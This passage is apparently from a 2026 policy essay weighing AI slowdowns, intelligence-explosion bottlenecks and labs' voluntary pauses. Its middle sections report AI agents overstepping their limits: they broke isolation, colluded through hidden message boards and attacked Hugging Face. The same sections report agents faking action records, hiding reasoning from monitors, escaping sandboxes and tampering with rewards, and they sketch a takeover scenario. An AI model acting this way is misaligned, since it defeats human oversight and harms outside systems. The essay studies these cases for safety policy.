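where ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. Let *L* grow without limit while *E* stays at 1. The term *L*^ρ then shrinks to nothing, and the pace can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the case of ρ = −0.2, where unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

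At the limit of 30 times the pace, a year's progress would take 12 days, but a lab would be far below that limit at first. By the same formula, 100 times as much research labour makes progress only 6 times faster. The limit would be 2 instead of 30 if ρ were −1, and there is no limit if ρ is zero or above. Researchers at Epoch AI, whom the essay quotes, think that ρ is decisive and know of no good estimate of it. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from how labs responded to changes in the prices of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive.

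Better software would ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. That helps if tests on small models reliably show what will work on large ones. But if experiments are informative only when they use models a fixed fraction of the size of the newest one, they must grow as fast as the newest models, and the same chips can't run any more of them than before. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out an explosion driven by software alone in that case, but say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

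Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in little runs, so an AI that could only test ideas on small models might have dismissed it. But labs may have found such methods because they had ever more chips and looked for ways to make good use of them. With a fixed supply, they might have found different methods.

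Over a longer period the supply can grow, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. This loop, which Cunningham and colleagues include in their fullest model, can sustain an acceleration even if the software loop can't. But it is slower, because factories and data centres take years to build. Shortages of power and capital can also slow it, as can local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

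### People, training runs and physical limits

Amdahl's law also limits gains in the software itself. If two processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them 50 times more efficient, overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress looks explosive while the easy part improves, then stalls when the hard part accounts for most of the compute, unless AI learns to do the hard part too.

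Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR has looked for this effect in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Participants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. By then, each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. The models have made only small contributions so far. But they started from code that experts had already optimised heavily, so the test shows how agents perform after the easy improvements have been made, not how much they add to a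 lab's less polished code.

Automation may overcome some of these limits. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others. When AI takes over more research tasks, it offsets some of the diminishing returns and strengthens the links between fields, as when better software helps design better chips. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough in both software and hardware. The result shows what is possible in principle, but nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest.

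Data could be another limit. Text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit where software can check the answer, as it can in much of AI research. A lab's models might therefore keep getting better at AI research while improving slowly at biology, where checking an idea can take months in a laboratory. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in a narrow set of skills than in all of them.

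Training also takes time, and a frontier run can last three months or more. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that if each generation of models takes at least three months, there can be no more than four a year. However large the improvements between generations, progress could become infinite by a given date only if the time between them shrank towards zero. Labs can shorten that time, for instance by improving an existing model after pretraining instead of starting again, but it is unclear how far this can go. Ord's argument rules out the mathematical infinity in the simple model, but still allows four very large steps in one year.

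Physical limits must also bring *r* below 1 eventually. If the code that runs a calculation already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, researchers can at most double its speed. Other parts of AI have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much further. Nobody knows how much improvement is still possible in total, and that matters more than the exact value of *r* for how capable the final systems would be.

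Chan and colleagues find a coherent path to an explosion that fits the existing evidence. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they accept that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. News reports made the claim sound firmer. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote that AI which automates its own improvement "will" create an explosion, though he added later that Chan and colleagues consider it far from certain. The evidence supports only "could", because the central estimates of *r*, though above 1, come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and the number that would settle the dispute over experiments is missing.

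### Forecasts and the assumptions behind them

Chan and colleagues suggest that by mid-2028 AI systems could complete research projects that take people several months. They call this a tentative extrapolation, and it assumes that METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to about four working years by June 2028. If it doubled every seven months, as it did before 2024, it would reach only six working weeks. Naam's objection to METR's chart, that agents inside the labs handle much shorter tasks, applies to both figures. The two sides disagree about whether success on tidy, checkable tasks carries over to the untidy ones that make up much of research.

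OpenAI's target of a supervised AI researcher by March 2028 is close to Chan and colleagues' date. In May 2026 Clark went further, giving a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. To get from OpenAI's target to Clark's forecast, AI would have to take over choosing what to research and judging unclear results, the skills at which agents have done worst in outside tests.

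Clark's 60% is much higher than the forecasts in a survey that METR published in August 2025, but his forecast is about what AI will be able to do, while the survey's are about how fast progress will go. The survey's experts gave a median chance of 20%, and its superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) a chance of 8%, that effective compute would grow three times faster by 2029. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips. Both Clark and the panel could be right if AI learned to build its successors and a shortage of chips then kept the pace from tripling. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since the panel answered before coding agents had shown most of what they can do.

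Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier labs. Lab staff have seen better models, but they also chose to work at companies that expect AI to be transformative. Seventeen of the 25 expected labs or governments to keep the systems most capable of AI research for internal use. If that happens, academics will see even less of the evidence that might change their minds.

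Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects steadier progress. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that models are becoming reliable at many tasks instead of superhuman at a few, and that AI will write code much better than people do but still face the existing constraints on software development. He and those who expect an explosion disagree about whether being far better at one part of research can remove the limits on the rest.

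The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took the opposite view in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence within a few years. The scenario assumes that algorithms will keep advancing much faster than the supply of chips. Josephson questions this assumption because the most valuable algorithms have needed the most compute to discover. If growth in compute slowed and software kept improving as fast as before, the AI Futures Project's assumption would look much stronger.

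## Weighing what a slowdown would gain and cost

Nobody knows yet whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself, so the case for slowing down has to work under uncertainty. It has three premises:

1. Labs are making AI more capable faster than researchers are learning to keep it safe.
2. If labs slowed down, researchers would use the extra time to catch up.
3. The gap is dangerous enough to justify what the delay would cost.

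The argument depends on all three. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but expects the labs to waste the extra time has no reason to want a delay. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, treats restraint as one factor alongside progress in safety research and better evaluation of risk. A lab that does well on the other two needs less delay.

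### Is safety falling behind?

Researchers have imperfect indexes of AI capability but no comparable measure of safety, so nobody can chart whether the gap between them is widening. It is easier to ask whether today's safety methods would work on the next generation of models. The AISI directors have doubts about that, and Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI's main monitoring tool is weakening. Both statements support the first premise without comparing how fast capability and safety are advancing.

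Some of the news is more encouraging. In October, Zvi discussed a claim that individual neurons in a network mostly have a single meaning, so researchers could label them one by one. He thought people had overreacted to it, but he lowered his estimate of how hard the safety problem is. Capability growth may also slow down without intervention. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress requires more research spending than the last. So far, though, the labs have managed to fund the increases.

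### What happened at Hugging Face

Amodei says he changed his mind in September because of the acceleration and the July attack on Hugging Face. The most detailed outside account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research.

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness, and under the instructions any other route would count as a failure. The test designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and began to work together. They soon knew how to produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring software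 would check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents had faked part of the record of their actions, though every fake the investigators found was a small test. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined in anyway. However, they were trying to fool a piece of software, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

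The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making errors. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. This makes the incident weaker evidence about the products people use, but not about what can go wrong inside a lab, where research automation takes place. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse.

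### What follows from it

The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said that the attack was loud and used old techniques, and that someone should have stopped it. In *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport saw the attack as a sign of unpredictability, not of a rogue intelligence, but he wrote before the investigators had described how the agents cooperated.

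Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known sceptic. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the danger does not worry him. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) gives a fuller account of the interview, including his reasons. He argued that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and that they got out because its sandboxes, the sealed environments for such tests, were terribly designed.

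LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, but wrong that the agents did as they were told, since their instructions prohibited what they did. A better sandbox would contain such agents without reducing their tendency to try to escape. LeCun also says that labs don't yet understand security well enough. If he is right, they need time to learn, which is an argument for slowing down.

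Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the labs, has a different objection. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, his reply to Anthropic's June warning, he pointed out that the company had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He thinks artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything a person can, will require new ideas. He may be right about that, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from general intelligence and were not under human control. Marcus himself wrote that the argument for slowing down "should be considered".

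At the other extreme, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, where it could recruit later models and weaken the systems meant to find it. She isn't predicting a takeover within six months, though some readers thought she was. Her percentage is an intuition, since nobody can measure how close a takeover is. Each later step in her scenario also requires people to keep missing what the agents are doing.

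Zvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that OpenAI noticed only after the attack. The lab had every reason to watch its most capable models, yet it failed to see them cooperating for about two months. This seems to me the most worrying fact about the incident, because it does not depend on any theory about what the agents wanted.

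### What would anyone do with the time?

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Bengio signed it, as did Musk, who founded xAI the same year, but no leading lab paused.

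Amodei objects that in 2023 nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He compares learning about alignment from that year's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now that models misbehave in ways researchers can study, he believes one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His argument covers research on how models behave, but other preparations did not need capable agents. A lab could have started securing its servers in 2023, and a government could have hired inspectors and written rules for reporting incidents. Both would have been useful in July 2026. Amodei also argued for carrying on because others would go ahead regardless, and he was still saying so in January 2026, as Zvi reports in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. That is a reason to doubt that a slowdown would hold, but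 it doesn't show that the extra time would be useless.

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run, from November to January, gives a first idea of how a lab would use the time from a slowdown. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams for RL, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. Its most sensitive models must now run on tightly restricted computing clusters, and staff are reviewing RL tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. These measures of effort don't show whether the next model will behave better. Anthropic has promised to delay the run further if the improvements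 fall short in January.

A lab can also do more for safety without slowing down. Raising safety's share of Anthropic's research compute from about 6% to 12%, for example, would double the compute for safety and cut the compute for everything else by only about 6%. If safety research lacks only chips and people, moving them from other work sacrifices less than waiting. A slowdown helps most with work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use, training inspectors or passing a law.

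### Can AI speed up safety research as well?

If agents could speed up safety research as much as they speed up capability research, the gap might close without a slowdown. The best evidence that they can comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which has two Anthropic-affiliated authors. The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering the user and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to train these failures out of small open-weight models.

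Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and each agent had up to 48 hours. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. A method that does very well on two tests but makes no improvement on a third therefore scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

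The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

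The contest was uneven, though, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well by luck. Agents do have a real advantage in trying many things, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, but that isn't evidence that they have better ideas.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the problem a lab actually faces. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought the model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the audit measured the same ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, and nobody checked whether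 the gains would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

The study was also fast because its experiments were short. In 48 hours an agent can run at most 96 half-hour experiments one after another. Some failures may appear only when agents work for days, as they did in July, and 96 three-day experiments in a row would take more than nine months. Chen and colleagues worry that the need for long experiments will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. If AI made capability research twice as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast, each advance in capability would come with a quarter less safety research than before.

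Some safety questions have no test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents without bad intentions could still produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. The lab would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. A flawed argument for safety may look just like a sound one, whereas a failed capability experiment usually shows up as a worse score. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly through reruns in the hope of a luckier score, and these agents were not trying hard to hide it.

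So automation probably helps most with failures researchers already understand. Cooperation among hundreds of agents was not one of the ten, and before July few people would have thought to include it.

### Lost cures and lost growth

The most serious harm from delay is the deaths that better AI would have prevented. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a large share of those deaths, a one-year delay could result in millions more deaths.

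However, delaying frontier AI development by a year would not necessarily delay cures by a year. Scientists would still have the existing models, which many have barely begun to use, and drug trials take years no matter how quickly an AI designs the drug. The delay would do the most harm where progress depends on an idea that only a stronger model would produce.

The economic cost of a slowdown is easier to see in share prices than in people's lives. TimesLIVE reports that chipmakers, cloud providers and data centre builders are relying on the labs' demand for new hardware for their growth, though some analysts think existing orders and the use of current models could keep companies such as Nvidia growing. A fall in these companies' shares reflects what investors expect to lose. The loss to society is smaller if the money goes to something else useful, and larger if AI would have raised productivity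 across the economy.

### A jump when the pause ends

Another objection is that a pause only delays progress, which then arrives all at once. Labs that hold back from large training runs can still buy chips and test ideas on small models, building up unused capacity known as an overhang. If chips and software efficiency each improve threefold a year, a lab that waits a year can then train a model with nine times the effective compute in one step.

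That model would be no more capable than the one the lab would have had without the pause. The danger is that nobody would have seen the models in between, which might have revealed a problem while it was still mild. The pause would also have gained less time than it seemed to, because the lab would return to its old trend almost at once.

The objection is strong against a long pause that ends on a fixed date and covers only large runs. It is weak against Anthropic's six weeks, in which growth at the same rate would multiply effective compute by only about 1.3. Pacing avoids much of the problem by allowing progress in small steps, as long as the limit stays in place afterwards and applies to the size of each step. Limiting the supply of chips would prevent part of the build-up, but software would keep improving.

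### Who gains power in the meantime?

Someone must have the power to enforce a slowdown. A government that can stop a training run can also decide who may train a model. Opponents of an indefinite worldwide pause fear that the surveillance it requires could lead to permanent tyranny. Strict rules could also leave the best systems with a few large companies. LeCun worries about that more than he worries about extinction.

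Going fast also concentrates power. If a lab gets the equivalent of millions of researchers and keeps its best models for itself, it may gain more influence than any regulator could give it. Amodei argues that a slower pace gives the public time to decide how society should use AI. That works only if people outside the labs know what the labs have built, and they wouldn't learn this from a waiting period when only the company can study its new model.

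### The case for stopping altogether

Many of the people most worried about AI think pacing is far too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that present methods give developers no reliable control over the goals a superintelligence would have. They say tests on weaker systems can't settle the question, because those systems couldn't win a conflict with humanity, and humanity couldn't recover from the first serious mistake with a system that could. They want an international halt.

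The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban only on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Work on narrower systems, such as those for finding new drugs, could continue, so the ban would sacrifice fewer benefits than a halt to all AI development.

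Zvi criticises Amodei's November essay from the same side. He finds no explanation of why Anthropic can build such systems safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't, but Zvi finds no explanation of why it would notice in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. If so, Amodei's real objection is about rivals; otherwise, he would need to defend his claim that the benefits outweigh the risk.

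A common objection to a slowdown is that researchers can learn to control stronger models only by building them. Amodei's bacteria comparison supports this, but he also calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety researchers could spend years learning from today's models without needing stronger ones.

The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Amodei's proposed regulations would let development continue unless a model fails to meet the required standard, while the 2025 statement would stop it until scientists agree that it is safe. Scientists might never agree, which would make a temporary ban permanent. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the risk, developing the same system more slowly would only postpone the disaster.

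### One year's delay in numbers

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody delays, and *r* the share of that chance that a year's delay removes. Let *m* be the share of a year's deaths that people fail to prevent because better AI arrives a year late. With 8 billion people alive and 60 million deaths a year,

expected lives saved by the delay = *p* × *r* × 8 billion

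lives lost to the delay = *m* × 60 million

TimesLIVE reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. The table's first row uses 10%, and the other inputs are invented.

| Case | *p* | *r* | *m* | Saved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 10% | 20% | 80 million | 12 million |
| AI is much less dangerous | 0.1% | 10% | 20% | 0.8 million | 12 million |
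| Labs waste most of the time | 10% | 1% | 20% | 8 million | 12 million |
| AI would have prevented every death | 10% | 10% | 100% | 80 million | 60 million |
| A jump after the pause adds risk | 10% | −5% | 20% | −40 million | 12 million |

With *m* at 20%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. In the most favourable case for AI medicine, that threshold rises to only 0.75 points. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on *p* and *r*. LeCun would put *p* close to zero, which makes any delay a waste. Yudkowsky wants a halt because he would put *p* close to one but would expect *r* to be tiny for a slowdown.

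People argue much more about *p* than about *r*, although labs have far more influence over *r*. A year's slowdown could be worthwhile even at a fairly low *p* if labs use it to secure their systems and study their agents, but it could be harmful even at a high *p* if they use it to stockpile chips for a larger jump.

The calculation leaves out smaller disasters, the value of growth and the number of years each person loses. It also excludes everyone not yet born, and including them would change the result enormously.

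### Formal models of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered the vast number of people who might live in the future and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people alive today, all of whom will eventually die without some radical advance in medicine. For them, he argued, superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

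With figures like Bostrom's, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it can keep them as healthy as young adults. Building it would therefore increase their expected lifespan unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. But this compares building it now with never building it. If it is delayed by a year, only the people who die in that year miss out, about 0.75% of everyone alive, so waiting still increases expected lifespan as long as each year lowers the risk by more than about that much.

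Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before using it fully, because safety researchers would learn most from the system itself. This fits Amodei's view that researchers learn little from early pauses. But developers would have to hold back when they are most tempted to use the system. They would also have to keep it contained during testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during that kind of testing.

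The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), society can run AI for *T* years, during which consumption grows by 10% a year and there is a 1% chance of extinction each year. The best *T* maximises

e^(−0.01*T*) × *u*(*c*)

where the first term is the chance of surviving and *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, with today's consumption set to 1.

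If *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, each further year of growth adds 0.1 to *u*, while the risk reduces the expected value of *u* by 1%. The two balance when *u* reaches 10, after 40 years. People are then 55 times richer, having accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra wealth shrinks faster, so that *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, they should stop after about four and a half years and a 4% chance of extinction, because even infinite wealth could only raise the value of their lives from 6 to 7, while extinction would eliminate that value entirely.

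Jones finds that if AI also lowers death rates through better medicine, even people who care little about extra wealth should accept considerably more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the choices Americans already make about paying for safety, which imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's income to a typical worker. In his model, it is generally worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even allowing for the possibility that the money achieves little and giving no weight to future generations. A slowdown is one way to spend that money, but to be the better use of it, a slowdown would have to reduce the risk by more than safety research costing the same amount.

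## Judging voluntary pauses when rivals carry on

A slowdown can reduce risk only if something actually slows. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used words such as "pause" and "delay" for anything from switching off a few risky training tasks to stopping nearly all work on a company's best models. Five questions help to tell these apart:

1. What stopped?
2. What went on?
3. How long did it last?
4. What condition ends it, and who decides whether the lab has met it?
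5. Who outside the company can confirm the answers?

| Measure | What stopped | What went on | How long | What ends it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks | Safer research environments, wider monitoring | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by teams of agents | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in its repairs | Two outside groups had not verified fixes to its internal system |
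| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Work on other models | Indefinite | No public condition | Press reports |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Other RL | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | New monitoring or a manual review | Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | Small-scale research | At least six weeks | Anthropic's judgement in January | Anthropic's own account |
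| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Safety and security work with that model | 14 days per model | The calendar | Anthropic's own account |

### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered only the latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Work on customer products continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra that month, most of the computing capacity this freed went to other models.

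OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer because it wanted "more evidence of alignment" first. The run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had not specified a test or score that would count as enough evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the company had met its own condition.

OpenAI now monitors much more of its research, a less noticeable change than the pause but one that may slow the company more. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If only a quarter of OpenAI's research compute needed this monitoring, the lab would get nearly 5% less research out of the same chips all year, whereas a complete two-week stop loses about 4% of one year.

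The September pause was broader and came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a rival that wanted to match the pause could not have known it was over.

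During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a common compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems, so the exercise helped outsiders too. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out harder routes, which matter because the agents in July made a great deal of effort.

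On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released its GPT-6.2 models by late November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an upgrade.

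### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a mistake left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended such tests of unreleased models, along with its higher-risk RL environments (practice tasks with their tools and scoring rules). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the suspension was meant to allow time to install real-time monitoring and harden the sandboxes.

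Anthropic had resumed most RL by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments stayed off until a person could review them, and others until a better monitor was ready. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's "more evidence of alignment", though Anthropic itself judges whether it has met them.

An earlier freeze at Anthropic shows what such a pause can achieve. In April the company stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, because staff were making new ones faster than its systems could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after staff had fixed them. But reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

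Anthropic also tested whether faulty environments make models dangerous by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the publicly available models Anthropic ran through the same security simulations behaved as badly. The experiment shows that fixing environments can matter a lot for safety, but it doesn't measure how much the April freeze improved Claude.

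Amodei described the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run as a precaution, mainly to secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted it. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic can therefore keep testing ideas and start in January with a better training method, which would make up some of the lost time.

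The 14-day waiting period will slow research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster, two weeks without it would set research back by about 1.3 days. Even if it would double the pace, the delay would be only seven days. The wait is more useful for giving people time to study a model before they use it to build its successor. Amodei wants a law to extend it to between 60 and 90 days.

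Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier and when their training is complete. It also decides what counts as safety research, which the new model is allowed to do from the first day. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, since training a model not to cheat on programming tasks may also make it a better programmer.

### Staff unease about unreleased models

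In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described an argument inside both companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Mills's sources said the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, which is enough to show that the concern is real but not to show how common it is among thousands of employees.

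Keeping a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it doesn't slow research automation. It could even speed up that work, because chips that would have served customers could run research agents instead. An internal model could also still escape. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic seems to agree that the risk remains, as a spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

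The report increased the pressure on Congress. Democratic Representative Greg Casar called for the employees to speak directly to the public, and Senator Brian Schatz called putting off action until next year "absolutely indefensible", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### Why slowing down alone can be irrational

OpenAI's rivals kept announcing new models during its September pause. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. These announcements don't show that either company sped up to exploit the pause, because models that came out in September had finished most of their training earlier. Any effect the pause had on the race will show in later models.

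Martin compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In an invented example, two labs compete for a prize worth 100. They split it evenly if they go at the same speed, but if only one slows down, the other gets 80. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both slow down, 20% if one does and 30% if neither does, and a disaster would cost each lab 100. Subtracting the expected cost of a disaster from each lab's share gives these payoffs, with lab A's first:

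| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 40, 40 | 0, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

If B slows down, A gets 60 by racing and 40 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore races either way, and so does B. Both end up with 20, when each would have had 40 if both had slowed down.

Slowing down alone costs a lab 30 of the prize and lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. In general, a lab should slow down alone if

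*q* × *L* > *d*

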